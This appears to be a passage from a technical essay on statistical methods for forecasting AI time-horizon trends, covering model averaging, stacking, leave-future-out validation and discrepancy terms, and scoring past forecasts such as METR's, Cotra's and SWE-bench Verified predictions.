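Here $P(S_k)$ is the weight before seeing the data, and the marginal likelihood $p(y \mid S_k)$ is the probability of the data averaged over the parameter values the shape's prior allows. Averaging over shapes adds one step to a simulation, because the program must pick a shape at random according to the weights before it draws from that shape's posterior.

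If shape $k$ has weight $w_k$ and gives a crossing date with mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, the variance of the date splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(T) = \sum_k w_k \sigma_k^2 + \sum_k w_k (\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the weighted mean date. The within-shape part, on the left, reflects uncertainty about the parameters. The between-shape part, on the right, reflects disagreement between the shapes. A forecaster who uses only one shape sets the between-shape part to zero.

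### Equal weights on three rising trends

The 125-year crossing dates in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* show how large the between-shape part can be. The table calculates each standard deviation by dividing the width of the 95% interval by 3.92, which assumes a normal distribution. This is only approximate, because the quadratic and power-law intervals stretch further towards late dates.

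| Trend shape | Mean date | Standard deviation, in years | Chance of crossing by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Jul 2032 | 0.60 | 0.5% |
| Quadratic | Dec 2029 | 0.94 | 87% |
| Power-law | Jun 2030 | 1.04 | 70% |
| Equal-weight average | Dec 2030 | 1.42 | 52% |

The within-shape variance is about 0.8 years squared and the between-shape variance about 1.2, so the choice of shape accounts for roughly 60% of the total. For the nearer threshold of one month, it accounts for just under half. The averaged 95% interval for the 125-year threshold spans five years, from about June 2028 to June 2033, compared with 28 months for the linear trend alone.

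The averaged distribution has two peaks, in early 2030 and mid-2032, with a dip in 2031. The mean date of December 2030 lies between the peaks, so it describes neither the superexponential trends nor the linear one.

Equal weights also favor superexponential growth, giving it a probability of two thirds because two of the three shapes are superexponential. A forecaster who splits the weight evenly between exponential and superexponential growth, with a quarter each for the quadratic and the power law, gets a 39% chance by the end of 2030 instead of 52%. Moss considers someone who believes only in superexponential growth and has no preference between the two curves. For that person, the chance is 78%.

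### Adding a trend that never crosses

Moss's saturating trend almost never reaches 125 years. If it has weight $w$ and never crosses, then

$$P(T \le t) = (1 - w)\,P(T \le t \mid \text{other shapes})$$

The crossing probability cannot exceed $1 - w$, however distant the deadline. The variance split no longer applies, because a draw that never crosses has no crossing date. The next table keeps equal weights among the three rising trends.

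| Weight on the saturating trend | Chance by end of 2030 | Highest possible chance | Median crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52% | 100% | Nov 2030 |
| 10% | 47% | 90% | Mar 2031 |
| 25% | 39% | 75% | Oct 2031 |
| 40% | 31% | 60% | Jul 2032 |
| 60% | 21% | 40% | never |

Raising $w$ from 0% to 25% delays the median by almost a year, and at 50% or above there is no median date. The data provide little help in choosing $w$, because the four shapes predicted left-out results almost equally well. The choice therefore depends mainly on the forecaster's priors, as Moss points out.

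The forecast also depends on the prior for the height of the ceiling. In the earlier example with a ceiling up to 20 doublings above 16 hours, a saturating trend had a 30% chance of passing 125 work-years. With that prior and a $w$ of 25%, the highest possible chance of passing it would be 82.5% instead of 75%. A forecaster who reports only $w$ therefore leaves out part of how the plateau affected the forecast.

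### Posterior weights and the width of the prior

Calculating the weights from the data, as Draper did for the O-rings, is less objective than it sounds, because the marginal likelihood depends heavily on how wide a prior each shape has for its parameters. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a parameter that probably lies between −1 and 1 and has a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10. Increasing that standard deviation to 100 hardly affects the estimate of the parameter, because both priors are nearly flat over the relevant range, but it divides the posterior probability of the statistical model by about 10.

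The same thing happens when a forecaster compares a straight trend with a quadratic one. Suppose the data put the bend $z$ standard errors away from zero, and the prior for the bend is normal, centred on zero, with a standard deviation $r$ times that standard error. If the two shapes otherwise have the same priors, the ratio of their marginal likelihoods is

$$\frac{p(y \mid \text{quadratic})}{p(y \mid \text{linear})} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}}\,\exp\left(\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{r^2}{1 + r^2}\right)$$

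The exponential raises the quadratic's weight for fitting better, and the fraction in front lowers it for spreading its prior over bends that the data rule out. If the bend is two standard errors above zero and the starting weights are equal, the quadratic gets a posterior weight of 42% with $r = 10$ and 7% with $r = 100$. The fitted bend changes by only 1%, so the quadratic forecast stays practically the same. With the dates above, however, the lower weight reduces the chance of crossing by the end of 2030 from 37% to 6%.

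Priors that are harmless when fitting a single shape can therefore distort a comparison between shapes. AI coding tools chose the priors in Moss's fits, and those priors could largely determine any posterior weights calculated from the fits.

Bayesian model averaging also assumes that one of the listed shapes is true. If none is, the closest shape will eventually get all the weight as data accumulate. The between-shape variance then shrinks to zero, and the averaged forecast is as overconfident as a forecast from one shape.

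### Stacking

Yao and colleagues recommend a different way to choose weights, called stacking, which does not assume that the truth is on the list. Stacking looks for the mixture that best predicts left-out data:

$$\max_{w}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, S_k)$$

The weights must be non-negative and add up to one. For each data point $y_i$, the inner sum is the probability that the mixture assigns to that point when fitted to all the other points.

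In one of their tests, the data came from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.4, while the eight candidates had means of 1 through 8. With enough data, Bayesian model averaging put all its weight on the candidate with a mean of 3. Stacking kept a combination of candidates and predicted new data better. When the researchers added extra copies of the candidate with a mean of 4, Bayesian model averaging gave that candidate more and more weight, but the stacked forecast stayed the same. That stability is useful for a list like Moss's, where the quadratic and the power law are closely related.

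Stacking has a more serious weakness for distant forecasts. It sets the weights by how well the shapes predict results within the existing data, where Moss's four shapes barely differ. If the linear and saturating trends gave identical predictions for every left-out result, every split of the weight between them would score equally well. The chance of 125-year horizons by the end of 2033 is about 99% on the linear trend and close to zero on the saturating one, so stacking would allow any probability in between. In practice the predictions differ slightly, and those small differences would determine the weights.

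A simpler method makes each weight proportional to $e^{\text{ELPD}}$, where ELPD is the leave-one-out score, but it can give one shape nearly all the weight because of a small difference in score. Moss's scores differ by up to six points, and $e^6$ is about 400, so the better of two shapes six points apart would get 99.8% of the weight. Yao and colleagues correct for this by repeatedly reweighting the data points at random and averaging the resulting weights. With this correction, the better shape would get about 83% if the six-point difference had a standard error of six points.

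Small samples are another problem. Yao and colleagues found leave-one-out scores unreliable when there were fewer than five data points per parameter. With a dozen AI systems, the saturating curve has only three data points per parameter. Moss has thousands of task results, but they come from a small number of AI systems and help estimate the difficulty of individual tasks much more than the shape of the trend.

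A weighted mixture can also fail because the truth is not a mixture of the candidates. Yao and colleagues raised this caution, and Yoo (2018) repeats it in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*. In Yao and colleagues' test, a 60:40 mixture of the candidates with means of 3 and 4 has the correct mean of 3.4, but its variance is 1.24, while the true variance is 1. If AI progress stays exponential until 2028 and then abruptly drops to a slower steady pace, no set of weights on Moss's four shapes will produce a draw with that break, because all four are smooth curves.

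### Leaving out the future

Leave-one-out scores also give a misleading impression of how well a trend predicts the future. When the missing point lies in the middle of a series, the analyst predicts it with the help of later points. A forecaster has no later points. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, describe a stricter test. The analyst fits the first $i$ observations, predicts the next $M$, adds one observation to the fit and repeats:

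$$\text{ELPD}_{\text{LFO}} = \sum_{i=L}^{N-M} \log p(y_{i+1}, \dots, y_{i+M} \mid y_1, \dots, y_i)$$

$N$ is the number of observations, and $L$ is the smallest number from which the analyst is willing to forecast.

The researchers applied this test to 98 yearly measurements of the water level of Lake Huron. Predicting one year ahead scored −93.5, compared with −88.9 for leave-one-out prediction. For about 1,200 years of cherry blossom dates in Japan, the scores were −2,345.7 and −2,340.3. The leave-one-out scores were about five points too high in both cases. In simulations, the bias was largest for series with a trend. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) also found leave-one-out unsuitable for measuring forecasting performance, in a simulated series where each value depended strongly on the one before. Five points is close to the largest gap between Moss's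 shapes. The datasets are too different for a direct comparison, but a forecasting test might rank those shapes differently than leave-one-out does.

This test also shows why posterior weights depend on the width of the prior. If $L$ is zero and $M$ is one, the score equals the logarithm of the marginal likelihood. It then includes a prediction of the first observation from the prior alone, which is poor if the prior is very wide. A larger $L$ removes such early predictions from the score, and a forecaster can use the remaining ones to choose stacking weights.

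For AI trends, the main obstacle is the shortage of data. A set of 12 AI systems, with at least eight in the first fit, allows only four predictions of the next system. Most of these reach only a few months ahead, while Moss's mean dates for 125 years are four to six and a half years after the data end. A test over four years would have to start from the handful of AI systems released before 2022. Bürkner and colleagues also warn that testing predictions too many steps ahead may be unwise for some time series, because the predictions become very uncertain. Leave-future-out scores can therefore identify a shape that forecasts the next year badly, but not which of the remaining shapes will be right in 2030.

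### Flexible trends and discrepancy terms

A forecaster can fit one larger statistical model that contains all the shapes instead of weighting them separately, which Yao and colleagues would prefer when it is feasible. The quadratic becomes a straight line when the bend is zero, and the power law becomes one when the exponent is one. A forecaster could fit only the quadratic, with a prior that favours small bends. This removes the need for weights, but the prior for the bend has much the same influence on distant dates as the weights had.

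A more general approach, which Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed in 2001, adds an explicit term for the error in the assumed shape. For an exponential trend, the equation becomes

$$\log_2 h = a + bt + \delta(t) + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the scatter of individual AI systems and $\delta(t)$ is the discrepancy, the gap between the straight line and the true trend. Kennedy and O'Hagan gave the discrepancy a Gaussian process prior, a probability distribution over smooth curves, centred on zero.

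O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, tests the idea on a simple machine. Without friction, effort $x$ would produce output $0.65x$, but losses reduce the true output to $0.65x/(1 + 0.05x)$. An analyst who fits a straight line $\beta x$ to data with $x$ between 0.1 and 4 will get a $\beta$ of about 0.565, not 0.65, even with unlimited data, and will become more confident in that wrong slope as the data grow. At $x = 6$, the line predicts an output of 3.4, while the true value is 3.0.

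With a discrepancy term, predictions inside the range of the data become accurate and improve as data accumulate. At $x = 6$, extra data from below $x = 4$ don't help. Far from the data, the discrepancy returns to its prior, and the forecast is the fitted line with a wide margin that may still be too narrow. Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, explain that the data cannot separate the parameters from the discrepancy, because for any slope, some discrepancy curve makes the sum match the observations. Only meaningful prior information can separate them.

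The choice of prior has a large effect on AI dates. Suppose the discrepancy on Moss's linear trend has a standard deviation of one doubling at every date. Since a doubling takes 4.3 months, this widens the 95% interval for 125 years from 28 months to only about 33, and the quadratic's mean date of December 2029 remains well outside it. Suppose instead that the growth rate itself drifts at random, with a standard deviation of $s$ doublings a year after one year. After $t$ years, the drift has changed the log horizon by an amount with standard deviation

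$$s\sqrt{\frac{t^3}{3}}$$

If $s$ is 0.5, the drift amounts to 4.9 doublings by July 2032, or 21 months of growth at the linear pace. If $s$ is 0.25, it is half that. Over two years of data, the two values give drifts of about 0.8 and 0.4 doublings, which would be hard to tell apart when individual AI systems scatter by half a doubling. A forecaster therefore has to choose much of the long-range uncertainty rather than estimate it from the data.

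O'Hagan could improve the prior for the machine because he knew that friction causes no loss at zero effort and a growing loss as effort increases. AI forecasters do not agree even on the direction of the discrepancy. Automated research would make it positive, while shortages of computing power or data would make it negative.

### Widening the interval by judgement

Climate scientists have faced a similar problem, because all their models may share the same errors. In its 2013 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged the range covering the middle 90% of model projections for global temperature only "likely" to contain the true value. The assessment's chapter *Long-term Climate Change* defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%. If errors are normally distributed, treating a 90% range as a 66% range multiplies the standard deviation by 1.7.

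The same factor would stretch Moss's linear interval for 125 years to between mid-2030 and mid-2034. The chance of crossing by the end of 2030 would rise from 0.5% to 7%, still far below the 70% and 87% from the superexponential trends. Widening the interval makes the forecast less confident but doesn't move its centre, so it corrects poorly for a bend in the trend, which would shift every date in the same direction. The factor of 1.7 also reflects a judgement about climate models, and there is no particular reason to use the same value for AI trends.

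Sometimes the right correction is to narrow the range rather than widen it. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC narrowed the range of its model projections by constraining them with observed warming, and combined the results with those from an emulator, a simpler climate model. Constraining projections this way works when past observations help show which ones are too high or too low. So far, observations of AI progress have done little to show which long-range trend shape is right.

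### One probability or several

The main argument for a single averaged probability is that people need one to make decisions. Suppose a precaution is worth taking if the chance of 125-year horizons by the end of 2030 is above 10%. The linear trend alone gives 0.5%, and the two superexponential trends average 78%. Someone who refuses to weight the trends still has to decide whether to take the precaution, and acting on the linear trend alone amounts to giving it a weight of 100%.

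Deciding whether to take the precaution doesn't require precise weights, so people who disagree strongly about the weights could still agree on the decision. If growth is either linear or superexponential, the precaution is worthwhile once the superexponential trends have a combined weight above about 12%. If the three rising trends have equal weights, it is worthwhile as long as the saturating trend's weight is below about 80%.

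An averaged probability also hides the source of the uncertainty. A 52% chance could come from one well-supported trend whose crossing date falls near the deadline, or from three trends that give 0.5%, 70% and 87%. If the shapes disagree, evidence that shows which shape is right could quickly move the probability close to zero or up to about 80%. It may then be worth gathering that evidence, or choosing plans that are easy to reverse. Draper recommends that analysts show at least the forecast under each structure and its weight, so that readers can judge whether the average is sensible.

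A harder problem is that the true shape may be missing from the list. Omitting a shape gives it a prior weight of zero, which no data can raise. Draper advises including plausible structures whose predictions differ widely, rather than many variations on a favourite. He also considers reserving some probability for "other", but finds no principled way to decide how much to reserve or which outcomes to assign it to.

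A forecaster can still show how much an unlisted shape could matter. If "other" has weight $o$ and the listed shapes give a crossing probability of $p$, the overall probability lies between $(1 - o)p$, if the unlisted shapes never cross in time, and $(1 - o)p + o$, if they always do. With equal weights on Moss's four shapes, $p$ is 39% for the end of 2030. Reserving 20% for "other" gives a range of 31% to 51%.

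## Forecasts that can now be checked

Forecasters can only guess how much probability to reserve for a trend shape they haven't listed, but past forecasts can show how wide an interval had to be to contain what happened. The AI forecasts described so far are less than two years old, so the longest record comes from other technologies. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested trend forecasts on the costs of 53 products, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer.

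### Shocks that accumulate

A fitted line treats every deviation from the trend as temporary. If $y_t$ is the logarithm of a product's cost in year $t$ and $\mu$ is its average yearly change, the line is $y_t = y_0 + \mu t + e_t$, and an unusually cheap year has no effect on the next one. Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so a shock $n_t$ shifts all later costs. If the shocks are independent with standard deviation $K$, and the forecaster estimates $\mu$ from $m$ past yearly changes, a forecast $\tau$ years ahead has an error with variance

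$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The $\tau^2/m$ part is parameter uncertainty, because an error in $\mu$ adds up year after year. The $\tau$ part comes from future shocks and remains even if the forecaster knows $\mu$ exactly. Drawing slopes from a posterior and extending each one as a straight line leaves out the $\tau$ part, which makes the interval too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + m/\tau}$. METR's 2025 forecast of month-long tasks extrapolated four and a half years ahead from six years of data, so the factor is about 1.5 if log horizons follow a random walk.

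To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made hindcasts, which are forecasts from a past date using only the data available then. They estimated the drift from five yearly changes, forecast every later year in the record, then moved forward a year and repeated. This method allows 8,212 forecasts, of which they used the 6,391 that reach up to 20 years ahead.

The errors grew with distance as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. The likely reason is that good years tend to follow good years. The researchers therefore let each shock include a fraction $\theta$ of the previous year's noise, which multiplies the long-range variance by about

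$$\frac{(1+\theta)^2}{1+\theta^2}$$

A $\theta$ of 0.63 matched the errors, which makes the factor 1.9. Averaging direct estimates from the individual cost series gave only 0.25, which was inconsistent with the errors. The intervals were therefore well calibrated only after the researchers adjusted them to past errors, although they adjusted only one number for all the technologies. They could not determine whether their statistical model was correctly specified, because most of the series were too short.

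Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panels shows how much the extra uncertainty matters. Prices had fallen by about 10% a year, with a $K$ of 0.15 over 33 yearly changes. Extending that trend to 2030 lowers the price to 18% of its 2013 level. With uncertainty about the drift alone, the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 is about 0.006%. Adding independent future shocks raises it to 1.3%, and correlated shocks raise it to the 5% they reported.

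Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, with $K$ roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. If AI time horizons followed the same relation at METR's long-run pace, the 80% interval for month-long tasks would be about five and a half years wide instead of two. This estimate is rough because AI horizons have grown faster than any technology in the study. The fastest of those was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by more than half each year.

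The hindcasts are also less varied than their number suggests, because a third of the 8,212 possible forecasts come from a single series, the price of milk in the United States. Giving every technology equal weight did not change the overall results, however. The researchers also dropped 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies to drop, so the measured errors may be smaller than those to expect for a technology whose progress might stop. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), forecast costs from cumulative production, using the true future production figures. This tests the relation between production and cost, but a real forecaster would also have to predict production.

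### SWE-bench Verified

For AI, an early test came from *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025), which compared six ways of forecasting benchmark scores. Each started from either an AI system's release date or its training compute. Some predicted the score directly with an S-curve. Others first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a score. That measure was either Elo, a rating based on people's choices between pairs of answers, or PC-1, the single number that best summarises an AI system's results on several benchmarks.

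The researchers tested the methods on 38 AI systems and six benchmarks, always fitting them to older systems and predicting newer ones. The table gives the typical error for frontier systems, in percentage points.

| Intermediate measure | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The forecasts use release date and Elo because those figures were public for nearly all frontier systems. The backtest provides little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year ahead, since some of its test periods lasted only two months.

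They predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems, would reach about 55% by January 2026 with a simple set of tools and prompts, and 85% to 87% with the best publicly known setup. The setup already made a large difference, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with their simple tools and 62% with the best public ones. They estimated from 10,000 bootstrap samples that the best setup would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027.

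The best score was 80.9% in late February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The high forecast therefore overshot by four to six points, a smaller error than was typical in the backtest. The result doesn't test the 55% forecast, because it wasn't obtained with the same simple tools. It also couldn't refute the interval for reaching 90%, which still had a year and a half to run.

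OpenAI's main finding was that the benchmark was faulty. Reviewers examined 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If AI systems could not legitimately pass any of these, the highest possible score would be about 84%, below the forecast of 85% to 87%. A score of 80.9% would then mean that AI systems could solve almost every valid problem and that the forecast had underestimated their ability.

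Contamination has the opposite effect, so the score may overstate what frontier AI systems can do on unfamiliar problems. All the systems that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem details, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

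### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. The longest horizon in January was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because growth might have sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours.

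She gave up this forecast in early March, after METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By February, the horizon had apparently gone through half of the doublings she had expected for the whole year. She didn't take the exact figure literally, but she was also impressed by the detailed results. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. AI systems had also written a C compiler and a web browser, which would take people weeks or months. With ten months left in the year, she no longer found it plausible that AI systems would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by the end of it, and she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours.

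She also doubted that the trend would stay meaningful for tasks this long. People can usually divide a month-long project into smaller tasks much more easily than an hour-long one. If AI systems could reliably do 80-hour tasks and divide longer projects into tasks of that size, they might be able to work on projects of any length. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, but even partial success could make horizons grow faster than a straight-line extrapolation.

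In November, the measured horizon was about 40 hours, which was her original 80th percentile. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about 50 hours at the end of December. The January median would then be one doubling too low, and the revised guess at least one doubling too high. A result of 50 hours would be near the 90th percentile of the January forecast. That is not strong evidence against the forecast, since one outcome in ten should be at least that high.

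The March revision probably gave too much weight to one release. Steady growth from five hours in November 2025 to 40 hours a year later would have put the frontier at about eight hours in February, close to several of the corrected estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 in Alexander Barry's note for METR. A few months' progress had also misled expectations in the other direction. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled in August 2025 that an eight-hour horizon by that month had seemed possible. GPT-5 had just come out with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

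The January forecast is also hard to check precisely. Its 20th percentile was 15 hours, close to the 16-hour limit METR set for the suite Cotra had in mind. The 40-hour figure comes from the newer suite by Kinniment and colleagues.

### METR's forecast on a changed scale

The same change of suite makes it harder to check METR's 2025 forecast, which predicted that the time horizon would reach one month of work (167 hours) in mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. None of these dates has arrived, but the forecast trend also implies a horizon for every earlier date. Starting from o1's 39 minutes in December 2024, the central forecast implies about 7 hours in November 2026.

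To compare this with the new measurement, a forecaster needs to know how METR's suites relate to each other. METR reported that horizons on its January 2026 suite generally fell within the confidence intervals from the original one. Those intervals are wide enough to hide a systematic difference. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven AI systems that METR had measured on both suites and fitted

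$$\log_2 h_{\text{new}} = \alpha + \beta \log_2 h_{\text{old}}$$

Costa estimated $\beta$ at 1.21, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. A $\beta$ of 1 would mean that the new suite multiplied every horizon by the same factor. At 1.21, two AI systems that are five doublings apart on the old suite would be about six apart on the new one. METR's own doubling times are consistent with this estimate, since growth from 2024 onwards was 1.22 times as fast on the new suite.

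An increase from 39 minutes to 40 hours is 5.9 doublings. Dividing that by 1.21 gives 4.9 doublings, which corresponds to a horizon of about 20 hours on the original scale.

| | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| METR's central forecast | 7 hours |
| Early end of METR's 80% interval | 14 hours |
| METR's trend from 2024–2025 data only | 47 hours |
| Measured on the new suite | about 40 hours |
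| Converted to the original scale | about 20 hours (13 to 37) |

The range in the last row reflects only the uncertainty in $\beta$. The conversion also assumes that o1 has the same horizon on both scales and that the link between the first two suites applies to the third, which contains much longer tasks. Even so, progress has been faster than METR's central forecast on both scales. It is well ahead of the early end of the interval on the new scale and probably ahead of it on the original scale, though there it could be slightly behind.

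METR's date could still be right. The trend will cross in mid-2028 or later only if each of the two remaining doublings takes more than nine months, compared with 3.6 months now.

### Scoring a date before it arrives

The draws used to compute a crossing probability also give a distribution of horizons for every earlier date. A forecaster can record the distribution for, say, the end of each quarter and check it against measurements as they are published. The distribution must include the scatter of individual AI systems and the measurement error, because the published measurements contain both.

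The forecaster can then use the same kind of logarithmic score that Moss used for left-out results, here the natural logarithm of the probability density at the measured log horizon. Higher scores are better. Cotra's percentiles fit a normal distribution in doublings, centred on 24 hours with a standard deviation of 0.84. For an outcome of 40 hours, this forecast scores −1.13. Halving the standard deviation would lower the score to −1.59, because the narrower forecast gives less probability to results near 40 hours. The narrower forecast would score better for an outcome close to the median, with −0.05 against −0.74 at exactly 24 hours.

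Scoring forecasts only on whether horizons have crossed the threshold can favour the worse forecast. Horizons had not reached 167 hours by November 2026. If METR's long-run trend gave almost no chance of reaching 167 hours by then, its log score is close to 0. If the trend from 2024 and 2025 gave a 15% chance, its score is $\ln 0.85$, or −0.16, which is worse, even though it predicted the horizon on the new suite much better.

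Coverage is a simpler check. About 80% of outcomes should fall within 80% intervals. Measuring coverage takes many forecasts, though. Even if a forecaster's 80% intervals are correct, ten independent outcomes will include four or more misses 12% of the time. Very wide intervals also score well on coverage. Pimpale and colleagues gave a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033 for when AI will match human experts on RE-Bench. An interval that wide is likely to contain the outcome, but it helps little with planning.

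### Many forecasts of one trend

Coverage and average scores are most informative when forecasts fail for separate reasons. Most forecasts in this field rely on METR's horizons, so one unusually strong AI system or one faulty group of tasks affects them all. If $n$ forecasts have errors with a correlation of $\rho$ between each pair, their average is only as precise as that of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

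independent forecasts. With ten forecasts and a correlation of 0.8, this is 1.2. Ten successful forecasts of METR's trend would therefore be little more evidence for a method than one.

Farmer and Lafond had the same problem within each technology. The 34 yearly prices of solar panels produce 406 possible hindcasts, but these overlap heavily. So they simulated cost histories of the same lengths, made the same overlapping forecasts on them, and checked whether the real errors were unusual by comparison. They also had 53 technologies, whereas METR's horizon chart shows one trend.

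Costa's audit measured how concentrated the evidence on AI is. Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the public data did not support the planned analysis. In a sample of 62 AI systems, only seven had both a METR horizon and an estimate of training compute. Of 71 quantitative results in the sample, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. On a standard measure, the evidence was as concentrated as if it came from 1.85 equally important sources. The sample was not a complete record of AI evaluation, so these figures are only a rough indication.

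The audit also shows that changing a benchmark makes forecasts harder to score, because the choice of scale largely decides whether a measurement favours one trend or barely distinguishes between two. Suppose the long-run trend and the faster trend from 2024 and 2025 each had a standard deviation of one doubling for November 2026. On the new scale, the faster trend would give the measured horizon about 20 times as much probability as the long-run trend. On the original scale, it would give only 1.3 times as much, because 20 hours is more than a doubling away from both 7 and 47 hours.

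Seven AI systems are too few to settle how the scales are related. Costa calculated that detecting a 10% difference in slope would take about 31 systems measured on both suites. Over ten doublings, a 10% difference would shift the horizon by one doubling. Corrections to the analysis can also affect whether a forecast is judged correct. The mistake that METR fixed in March 2026 had raised the 50% horizons of recent AI systems by up to a quarter, with less effect on older ones. A forecast should therefore name the task suite and the method of analysis. METR would also need to keep running some AI systems on both old and new tasks.

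### Wrong parameters or the wrong shape

The pattern of misses over time can help show which part of a forecast was wrong, which a single miss rarely does. If the starting level was wrong, the error in doublings stays constant. If the slope was wrong, the error grows in proportion to time. If the trend bends steadily, the error grows with the square of time. Accumulated shocks usually produce errors that grow with the square root of time, but in any one case they can resemble the other patterns.

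On the new scale, METR's long-run forecast was 2.5 doublings too low after two years. Halfway through, the error would have been about 1.2 doublings if growth had been steady but faster than forecast, and about 0.6 if it had accelerated continuously. Claude Opus 4.5, released almost exactly halfway through, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, which was 1.2 doublings above the trend. This favours a faster steady pace since late 2024 over continuous acceleration. The evidence is weak, because AI systems scatter around the trend by about half a doubling and METR measured the two horizons on different suites.

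Whether this was an error in the parameters or the shape depends on the original fit. If a forecaster used only data from 2024 onwards, a steady pace somewhat different from the estimate would be an error in one parameter, but if they fitted a single line from 2019, the line should have had a break. Since o1, horizons have doubled every 120 days on the new scale and every 145 days on the original one. Both are faster than METR's 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, so uncertainty about the slope of a single line is unlikely to explain the miss. A temporary boost and a lasting change of pace would have looked the same so far, so the miss doesn't show what comes after the break.

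Successful forecasts are also weak evidence about the shape of a trend, because curves with different shapes often give similar forecasts for the first year or two. A break in the trend that has already happened can be hard to detect in a short record. Epoch AI found no clear acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark, but had only about a year of data from before reasoning systems appeared, so the test had little power to detect one.

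Pimpale and colleagues fixed the ceiling of their S-curve for SWE-bench Verified at 100%, so none of their 10,000 bootstrap samples allowed for a lower one. An error in the ceiling would have been hard to see while scores were far below it. By the time scores reached 80%, such an error could explain the forecast's whole miss, but so could slower progress. Scores alone could not separate the two explanations, and it took an audit of the individual problems to show that many were flawed.
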